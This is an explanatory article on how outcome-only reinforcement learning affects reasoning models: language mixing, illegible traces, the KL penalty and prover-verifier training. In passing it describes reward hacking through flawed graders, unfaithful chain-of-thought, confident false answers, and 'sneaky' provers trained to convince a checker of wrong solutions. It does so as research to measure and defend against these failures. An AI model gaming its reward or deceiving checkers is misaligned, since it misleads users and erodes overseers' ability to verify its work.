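# What outcome-only reinforcement learning leaves unprotected in reasoning and coding models

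## How outcome-only reward works and what it does not score

Outcome-only reinforcement learning trains language models by having a program check the result of each attempt and basing the reward on that result alone. The result may be the final answer to a mathematics problem or how a piece of code performs on a set of tests. Since 2024, developers have used the method to build models that write software and reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Scores on mathematics and programming tests have risen sharply. Over the same period, developers, users and outside researchers reported that some qualities the reward did not measure got worse or stayed poor. Readers could not follow the working, or found that it switched between languages. Code passed its tests but failed on other inputs, or was hard to maintain. Models gave confident false answers when "I don't know"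 would have been right. Judging how much the reward contributed to these problems requires some knowledge of what a training step does to a model.

### From imitation to reward

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces output by sampling one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 14.8 trillion tokens to pre-train the model underlying the systems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained to answer users.

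Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate example outputs. The model learns whatever the examples contain, including their language, layout, tone and habit of explaining each step, as well as the right answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it needs no example outputs. A grader scores each output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train many chat models, the grader is a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. People tend to prefer answers they can read, so this grader rewards clarity at least roughly.

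*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the same training objective but replaces the learned grader with a verification function. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), typical verifiers are pass/fail unit tests for code and exact matching for mathematical answers. Replacing the learned grader removes its errors and the cost of collecting human preferences, but it also removes the rough credit that the grader gave for clarity.

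### One training step

Most RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero is the most useful reference case because every difference between the two models comes from reinforcement learning.

For each question the model writes a group of outputs, 16 in R1-Zero's case. A program gives each output a reward. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages, which state how far each output lies above or below its own group:

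A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of output i, G is the number of outputs in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much any one output can contribute to an update, and a KL penalty discourages large departures from a reference model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each using 512 outputs from 32 questions.

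In the standard setting, every token of an output gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the output reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the decisive step along with any pointless detour, undefined symbol, or sentence in another language on the way to it. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, makes the related point that outcome-only rewards make it difficult to constrain intermediate reasoning.

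R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For a mathematics question, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, DeepSeek ran the code against a suite of test cases. It left mathematical proofs out of the training data because a program cannot easily judge whether they are correct. The format reward required the model to put its working between two markers and its answer after them, regardless of what the working contained.

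R1-Zero's reward was therefore not strictly outcome-only, because it included a format reward. That reward has little effect once nearly every output has the markers, because it then adds the same constant to every reward in the group, and subtracting the mean cancels it. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

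This worked very well by the measure that the reward did score. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7%. But the model's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added further training stages to address this in the model it released as DeepSeek-R1.

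### A worked example with four outputs

Suppose the model writes four outputs for one question. Two are correct, one clear and the other garbled, and two are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the number of outputs, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its statement of GRPO. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1, −1. (Dividing by one less than the number of outputs gives ±0.87.) Either way, the clear solution and the garbled one have the same advantage, so the update reinforces them equally.

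So far, the reward does not distinguish between the two styles. Now suppose that, for whatever reason, garbled outputs are correct 60% of the time and clear ones 50%. The garbled style might, for example, fit more working into the available space. Among 100 outputs, half in each style, 30 garbled and 25 clear outputs are correct, so the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Each correct output has an advantage of about +0.90 and each wrong one about −1.11. The advantages sum to about +5 for the 50 garbled outputs and −5 for the 50 clear ones, or about +0.1 and −0.1 per output.

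Every reward in this example is right, and no correct solution has lost a point for being clear, yet training now favours the garbled style. The pressure does not ease as the clear style becomes rare. When 90% of outputs are garbled, the average gap in advantage between the styles is still about 0.2. Chance variation would often hide a gap of that size in a single group of 16, but R1-Zero's training graded more than five million outputs, and a small, steady difference can add up over that many.

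*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If 8 of 16 outputs are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.9. A lone success on a hard question therefore strongly reinforces whatever style it happened to have. If all 16 are correct, all advantages are zero, so easy questions, where the model has the most room to write clearly, provide no training signal about clarity.

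### Why the KL penalty is a weak tether

The obvious protection for unrewarded qualities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Training multiplies this divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. If the reference model writes clearly, moving away from clear writing increases the penalty.

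The size of the penalty depends on β, which was 0.001 for R1-Zero. Suppose a garbled style makes up 1% of the reference model's outputs and training raises it to 100%. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.0046 of reward. A gain in accuracy of half a percentage point is enough to offset that. In the example above, where garbled outputs are correct ten percentage points more often, the gain is more than twenty times the penalty.

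DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. It explains that the model may move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The penalty therefore measured only how far the model had moved within the current 400-step stretch, and any loss of clarity in one of the 26 stretches became part of the reference for the next.

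There is a theoretical case for thinking better of the penalty, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty, every way of distributing probability over correct outputs earns the same maximum, so the objective has no preference among them. With the penalty, there is a single best distribution:

p(y) ∝ a(y) · exp(v(y)/β)

Here a(y) is the probability of output y under the reference model, and v(y) is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The exponential factor is the same for all correct outputs, so they keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the best distribution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. On this account, even a tiny β preserves style almost perfectly. For example, if half the outputs started out clear and half garbled,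 and 50% of the clear ones and 60% of the garbled ones were correct, the garbled share would rise only to about 55%.

A real model cannot reach that distribution, because it would have to produce only correct attempts, in either style, and a model that could do that would not need further training. Dymetman argues that a model which can only approximate the ideal will tend to concentrate on a few reliable outputs as β shrinks. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate distribution stays close to the reference model's proportions among the correct outputs and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is right 98% of the time. In his example, the concentrated distribution scores higher on the training objective whenever β is below about 0.06, and R1-Zero's coefficient was about sixty times smaller than that.

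Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar conclusion by treating the model as choosing between strategies, each with its own average reward. They prove that if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all probability on the best one, however strongly the reference model favoured others. In the 60% and 50% example, the gap is 0.1, and dividing it by a β of 0.001 gives 100. The penalised optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the garbled style by e to the power of 100, a number with 44 digits. Both results describe an end point that a finite training run may not reach. The strategies Huang and colleagues identified in practice were also methods of solution, such as different ways to solve the same mathematics problem, so applying the theorem to writing styles is an extrapolation,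 though the algebra is the same. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only opposes.

A larger KL coefficient can keep a model close to its starting point, but how much this hurts performance varies with the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model, always with the initial model as the reference. On the PantryPlan task, a coefficient of 0.3 kept the diversity of solutions at 0.93 on the paper's scale, close to the initial model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 82.5% of problems. On another task, MathIR, that success rate was only 20.7% with the same coefficient, compared with 81.6% for a rival method that retrains the model on its own stored correct solutions.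 These results concern diversity rather than readability, but both are properties of the starting model that a KL penalty might be used to preserve.

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero. DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, drops the penalty altogether, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. In both cases, nothing in the objective refers to the starting model.

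### Three routes to loss

An unrewarded quality can decline because of drift, conflict or grader error, and these causes need different fixes.

Drift occurs when an output earns the same reward with or without a quality such as clarity, as in the example of the four outputs, where clear and garbled solutions had equal advantages. The reward doesn't push the quality up or down, but updates aimed at accuracy can change it as a side effect. The change can go in either direction, so a model's writing could become clearer, and a decline in one run need not recur in the next. If drift is the whole explanation, a small reward for the quality should restore it with little loss of accuracy.

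In a conflict, losing the quality raises the reward. The example with 60% and 50% is a conflict, and so is any reward that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since a guess will sometimes be right. The decline should recur across runs and continue as long as training does, and restoring the quality will usually lower measured accuracy somewhat. Conflict can also vary in degree and between models. A style that helps a small model with a short output limit may be useless to a larger one.

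Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish two kinds of grader error: accepting incorrect answers and rejecting correct ones. A test suite that covers only some inputs makes the first kind of error when code handles those inputs but fails on others. An answer matcher that expects "0.5" and rejects "one half" makes the second, and so rewards a particular way of writing the answer. When a model gains reward through such a flaw instead of doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. The way to fix grader error is to improve the grader, because the KL penalty again offers limited help. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), any positive β keeps the share of bad outputs below 100%, but the share can settle arbitrarily close to 100% as β shrinks.

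*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes only this last route, stating that RLVR can fail only if a model finds solutions that pass verification without being correct. That is true if the output only needs to be correct, but drift and conflict can occur even with a perfect checker.

### Lost, or never taught

A weakness in a trained model may have been present before reinforcement learning. Base models don't behave like finished assistants, and developers normally teach them to do so through supervised fine-tuning and human feedback. If a developer skips those stages, the resulting model will compare badly with a finished assistant even if reinforcement learning did no harm.

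DeepSeek's figures can separate the two in a few cases, because the company tested the base model, R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary assistant that the company made from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Test | What it measures | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
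| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 64.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Practical programming | not reported | 12.2 | 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended answers, as judged by another model | not reported | 24.7 | 70.0 |

On IF-Eval, R1-Zero scores 12 points below its base model and almost 40 below V3. The drop from the base model is the better measure of the damage done by outcome-only reward, because V3 gained the other 27.5 points in training that R1-Zero never had. IF-Eval probably doesn't fairly test a base model with no training in following instructions, and if so, the true drop is larger. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Zero's training raised its score by 4.5 points, but a comparison with V3 would make this gain look like a 7-point loss.

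The gaps on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval are very large, but the table gives no figures for the base model, so it doesn't show how much of either gap is a loss from training. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's weakness in writing and open-ended questions to training that focused narrowly on reasoning tasks, which would mean that the model was mostly never taught these skills.

To show that reinforcement learning reduced some quality in a model, researchers need to compare its score with that of the same model immediately before that training, on the same test. Without this baseline, a low score shows at most that the quality is missing. Even if the score fell during training, the questions, the length limit or the algorithm could have contributed to the fall, as well as the reward. Separating their effects requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of the training and keeps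 the rest the same.

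## Language mixing in reasoning traces

Language mixing is the unnecessary use of more than one human language in a single reasoning trace or answer. A model might start an English problem in English, switch to Chinese for a paragraph, then switch back. A program can detect this fairly reliably, so mixing is easier to measure than clarity or maintainability. Researchers have trained models both with and without a reward for keeping to one language.

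### What counts as mixing

Language mixing here excludes translations the user requested and foreign phrases quoted from the question. Answering a Korean question entirely in English is a different mistake, because the text is consistent but in the wrong language. Illegibility is also a separate problem, since a trace written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. Mathematical notation and program code don't count as switches, because speakers of all languages share them. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) removes notation before measuring how often a model changes language and what share of its tokens is outside the prompt's language.

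Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, instead identify the language of each line and compute the entropy of the resulting proportions, H = −Σ p ln p. A trace in one language has an entropy of zero, while one that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03. But a trace written entirely in English in response to a Korean question also has an entropy of zero, so detecting a complete change of language requires another measure, such as the share of words in the question's language.

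### How people noticed it

DeepSeek's developers found that R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that mixing was common in the later training of R1 itself, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. *Magistral* (2025) describes preliminary experiments for the first reasoning models from Mistral, a French AI company. Without language constraints, the outputs frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They were still coherent, but Mistral considered them undesirable for users.

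Users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also noticed language mixing in January 2025. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* collected some of their posts. One user reported that o1 pro had started thinking in Chinese although none of the conversation's five or more messages was in Chinese. Commentators guessed that the cause was Chinese training data, or that some languages express certain problems in fewer tokens. OpenAI did not immediately offer Gizmodo an explanation. Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch that nobody could back up such observations about a deployed system because the models are so opaque. The posts are evidence that mixing reached a widely used product, but we can't determine from them whether the training reward contributed to it.

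### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for staying in the target language:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

If a trace has 400 words and 340 of them are in the target language, the language consistency reward is 0.85. DeepSeek adds this to the rest of the reward. Leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer with this trace earns 1.85, and a correct answer with a fully consistent trace earns 2. A correct answer reasoned entirely in another language earns 1, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language.

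The language reward also provides a signal on easy questions, where accuracy alone provides none. Suppose all four outputs in a group are correct and their language shares are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. GRPO gives the three consistent outputs an advantage of +0.58 and the mixed one −1.73, so a reward difference of only 0.1 produces a large difference in advantage when accuracy doesn't vary.

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward in an ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that used the same cold-start data as R1. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward and held steady with it. The two runs had comparable scores on the mathematics benchmark, but the run with the reward scored slightly lower on the coding benchmark.

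The two runs differ in one component, and the decline is relative to the same model earlier in training, so this is good evidence that consistency fell during reinforcement learning rather than being missing from the start. The evidence about why it fell is weaker. The unchanged mathematics scores suggest drift, while the lower coding scores suggest a mild conflict between consistency and accuracy. DeepSeek doesn't quantify the coding loss, though, and a slight difference in one small model could be chance.

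### Why would a model switch?

DeepSeek suggests that the base model may be the cause, since it learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The questions in R1's reinforcement learning were also all in Chinese or English. This would explain why R1-Zero mixed those two languages, but not why consistency kept falling in the ablation, when pre-training was already over. The other explanation is that switching languages helps a model reach correct answers, so outcome-only reward reinforces it. Both can be true, with pre-training supplying the second language and reinforcement learning increasing its use.

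Li and colleagues looked for the training stage at which language mixing appears. They tested models from two families on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in Chinese and in English. The reasoning models switched languages on at most 0.6% of problems when the prompt was in English, so the figures below are for Chinese prompts. QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model from the Qwen family.

| Model | Training after pre-training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
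|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | none | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | includes RLVR and the language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

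Li and colleagues identify RLVR as the critical stage, though they call the claim preliminary because RLVR models usually go through other training too. The Qwen figures fit the claim well. The DeepSeek figures fit less well, because R1-Zero was trained from its base model with only reinforcement learning, yet switched languages on fewer problems than the base model did. The researchers discount the base model's figures because it tended to ramble irrelevantly without stopping. That is reasonable, but it leaves R1-Zero without a usable baseline.

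R1-Zero also switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which appears to contradict DeepSeek's account of the two models. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, may be responsible. DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding in its own tests because it made long outputs more repetitive and results more variable. The choice of measure may also explain part of the discrepancy. R1-Zero seldom switched, but 0.82% of its tokens were not in Chinese, compared with 0.38% for R1 (last column of the table). By share of text, which is close to what DeepSeek's reward measures, R1-Zero was less consistent than R1.

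Li and colleagues found more direct evidence in several checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a small reasoning model. Language mixing increased as reinforcement learning went on, and outputs that switched languages did better than single-language outputs in the same group. Every output in a group answers the same question, so this gap can't come from switching being more common on easier questions. GRPO would then reinforce the switching outputs, so the reward would work against keeping to one language rather than merely allowing drift.

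### Does switching improve accuracy?

Li and colleagues tested whether language switching itself helps by preventing it. They blocked all tokens from the unwanted language while QwQ-32B-Preview was writing, so it could respond to Chinese prompts only in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 (p = 0.0017) but rose on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank problems like those in China's college entrance exam.

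The 5.6-point loss may come partly from how consistency was enforced. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned to write with both languages available, and blocking tokens can disrupt it mid-sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard constraint may reduce performance. A model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might lose much less.

Some kinds of switch look more useful than others. The model often used a single English word such as "undefined", which takes one token, while both Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. It also used English for technical terms. On hard problems it sometimes changed language completely after getting stuck, and often still failed. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help, then used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9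 on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five random data splits. If those gains are real, some of the model's own switches were reducing its accuracy.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of language mixing comes from reasoning in a language the model handles well, and that alternating between languages adds little. They tested three R1-distilled models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and restricted the reasoning to particular scripts. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did worst in the script of the question and much better in Latin or Chinese script. For Hindi, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing either alone, which is evidence against the idea that mixing is valuable in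 itself.

Mixing can also increase when a model is fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Wang and colleagues found that average entropy on the puzzles rose from 0.07 in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.23 in the distilled version, with smaller increases in two Qwen models. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language traces out of the examples, so the distilled models probably did not learn mixing by copying it. A likelier explanation, which the researchers also favour, is that training on mainly English and Chinese examples made the models rely more on those languages.

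### Cross-lingual collapse

The pressure to switch languages is much stronger when a model is far better in one than in another. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes "cross-lingual collapse", in which a model's reasoning reverts to the dominant language of its pre-training as accuracy rises. The same reward that produces mixed traces also produces fully collapsed ones, which are entirely in the wrong language.

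The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. The researchers trained three small models on these translations with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on the Ukrainian version, the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, and accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Both changes happened mainly between steps 100 and 250.

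The outcome depended on the model and the language. The same Llama model still wrote 94.1% of its words in Chinese after training on Chinese problems. Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept writing almost entirely in Ukrainian on Ukrainian problems, but on Thai problems its share of Thai words fell from 87.2% to 8.3%. OLMo2-1B, which was pre-trained mostly on English, ended up writing less than 15% of its words in the problem's language for all five languages.

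Harder problems can also trigger a collapse. Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on the Korean GSM8K problems, but only 14.5% when the researchers added more difficult ones. Its accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 was 46.7% with the harder problems in training and 27.1% without them. Some of that gain may come from practising on harder mathematics rather than from using English.

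For the Ukrainian run, the researchers tried a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's, which almost completely prevented the collapse but reduced the gain in accuracy. They also tried lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes outputs less random and so makes the model less likely to produce English solutions by chance. At the lower temperature, the model wrote 81.2% of its words in Ukrainian and got 65.6% of the GSM8K problems right. That is 11.8 points above its starting accuracy, compared with a gain of 17.1 points for the collapsed model, so most of the improvement on easy problems did not require English. On MATH500, however, it gained only 1.8 points, compared with the collapsed model's 12.0. Lower temperature also reduces exploration in general, which may account for part of the difference.

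These results are what we would expect if language consistency conflicts with accuracy. English solutions are correct more often, so the reward reinforces them, and keeping the model in Ukrainian lowers its accuracy. The results also help explain the small drop in performance in DeepSeek's ablation, since the models involved were strong in both Chinese and English.

### Who loses when a trace changes language?

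A Ukrainian speaker who only wants the answer to a sum is better off with the collapsed model. They may not notice the change, since Wang and colleagues found that final answers usually stay in the language of the question even when the reasoning doesn't. A pupil who wants to learn the method is worse off, and so is anyone who needs to find the mistake in a wrong answer but can't read English. An auditor who reads both languages, or has a good translation program, loses little.

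Requiring a readable trace therefore reduces accuracy most for speakers of languages that the model handles poorly, and very little for Chinese and English speakers. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes a compromise in which the model reasons internally and then writes a short explanation in the user's language. This would help the user, but it would help an auditor only if the explanation accurately described the reasoning behind the answer.

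### Repairs in R1 and Magistral

DeepSeek began removing mixed language before R1's reinforcement learning. To make the cold-start data, it sampled several R1-Zero solutions for each of thousands of questions and kept readable ones with correct answers, using a filter for mixed languages among other rules. DeepSeek-V3 then translated the reasoning into the language of the question, and human annotators checked the results. This keeps solutions that R1-Zero may have found by switching languages, without training R1 to imitate the switches. DeepSeek filtered out mixed traces again when collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later round of fine-tuning. Only the language reward has its own ablation, so we don't know how much the translation and filtering contributed.

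Mistral used a simpler reward. It translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. After removing mathematical notation and code, it ran a language classifier separately on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. An output earned 0.1 if all three were in the same language, another 0.1 for correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer.

The two schemes value consistency very differently. The table below leaves out R1's format reward and Magistral's penalty for very long outputs.

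| Output | R1's reward | Magistral's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning in the question's language | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Correct, reasoning in another language | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, reasoning in the question's language | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, reasoning in another language | 0 | 0.1 |

Under Magistral's scheme, a language switch that loses the bonus is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points. A few foreign words might not change the classifier's output, however, and the reward would then stay the same. Under R1's scheme, the reward falls as the amount of foreign text grows, so a complete change of language is almost never worthwhile, but a single technical term lowers the reward very little. In tests by Li and colleagues, 0.38% of R1's tokens were not in Chinese, which would reduce its reward by only about 0.004. This may be why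 R1 still switched at least once on more than a quarter of the Chinese problems.

Mistral reports that its changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language with minimal switching while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. It also found that the model could reason in languages outside the translated set. R1 follows the user's language less reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model may reason and respond in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, and suggests that the base model's training data may be responsible. The choice of questions for reinforcement learning probably also contributed, because a language reward applied only to Chinese and English questions gives a model no practice at staying in French or Hindi. On the logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.48 for R1 in French and 0.22 in Hindi, compared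 with 0.02 in English and 0.08 in Chinese.

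## Reasoning traces that people cannot read

Researchers have found reasoning traces in which random words, private shorthand and fragments of code interrupt ordinary English. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a write-up of experiments that began in autumn 2025, cites DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 as examples. o3 often used words such as "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" in odd places. Because a program can't easily detect sentences that make no sense, as it can Chinese words in an English trace, readability results depend a good deal on who or what does the reading.

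### Readability and three properties it is confused with

Readability is how well a reader can follow a trace. Suppose a model has to calculate the profit of a baker who sells 12 loaves at $4 each and spends $20 on flour. An unreadable trace might run "loaf twelve vantage 48, flour illusions under, craft 28". The revenue (48) and profit (28) are correct, but the reader has to guess how the model got from one to the other.

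A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a superficially coherent argument each time. Both arguments are easy to read, but they can't both be right. Because the pattern was systematic, something other than the stated arguments probably determined the answers.

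A trace is sufficient if a reader can reach the answer from it. "Multiply the loaves by the price, then subtract the costs" is clear and may accurately describe the method, but nobody could get $28 from it without seeing the question. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about a subtler failure, in which each step follows from the last but the trace skips critical reasoning that only a strong model can fill in.

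A trace can also be hard to read because it is too long. If the model finds the $28 and then rechecks it forty times, a reader with only a minute may not finish the trace, even though every sentence is clear.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* points out that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. Some researchers time people as they check solutions, and others ask a language model to grade the prose. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts each trace off before its answer and asks other models to predict the answer, which is closer to testing whether the trace contains enough information. A garbled trace with the right numbers in it might do better on that test than a vague but well-written one. Legibility scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

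### What correctness-only training did to human checkers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested readability on people in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including derivations written by humans. They then trained it on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose a lot. The solutions also grew longer because the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. A small KL penalty towards the starting model did not prevent this.

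The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The solutions came from the starting model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers gave no feedback on the judgements and had each contractor work for at most four hours. They collected 15,983 judgements and dropped four contractors who did no better than chance.

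Contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were less accurate and slower when judging the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

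This is good evidence of a loss during training, because it compares the model with itself before training, on the same kind of problem. It is less clear how much of the loss was in readability as defined above. A solution that works through the problem three times is hard to check in 45 seconds even if it is well written, so results under that time limit don't separate the effect of length from the effect of muddled writing. Contractors with five minutes might have done much better on the solutions from 3,000 steps, though probably not on the unintelligible later ones.

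### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to preserve legibility by making the model convince a much weaker one. They call the strong model the prover and the weak one the verifier. In most of the successful runs, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
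2. The prover learns to produce solutions that score well with the current verifier. Half the time its instructions are to be helpful, and the reward favours convincing correct solutions. The other half, its instructions are to be sneaky, and the reward favours convincing wrong ones.

The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions in its next round, so the same trick stops working. After seeing many plausible wrong solutions, it can no longer rely on surface polish, and the helpful prover has to lay out its steps so that a weak reader can check them.

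The reward that worked best heavily penalises unconvincing solutions. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. In the helpful role, a solution with a positive V′ earns V′ if it is correct and −V′ if it is incorrect. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it is correct. The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it trained less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed recognisably different styles, which let the verifier judge by style instead of learning to check the mathematics.

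By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover had also become considerably more accurate, though it improved only about half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with empty phrases about introducing "useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read, presumably because a strong verifier can follow a solution without the steps spelled out. The researchers can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures. They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without checking correctness. Each round eventually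 produced convincing solutions that were mostly wrong, and a small pilot found no significant improvement in human accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may overstate the unavoidable tax, because they used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggest leaving one model's working unconstrained and training another model to turn it into a readable justification.

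In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system from small open models. They first trained a solver for correctness, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, right or wrong, and for convincing the verifier when that answer was right. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained with their version of the older method was right 22.3% of the time.

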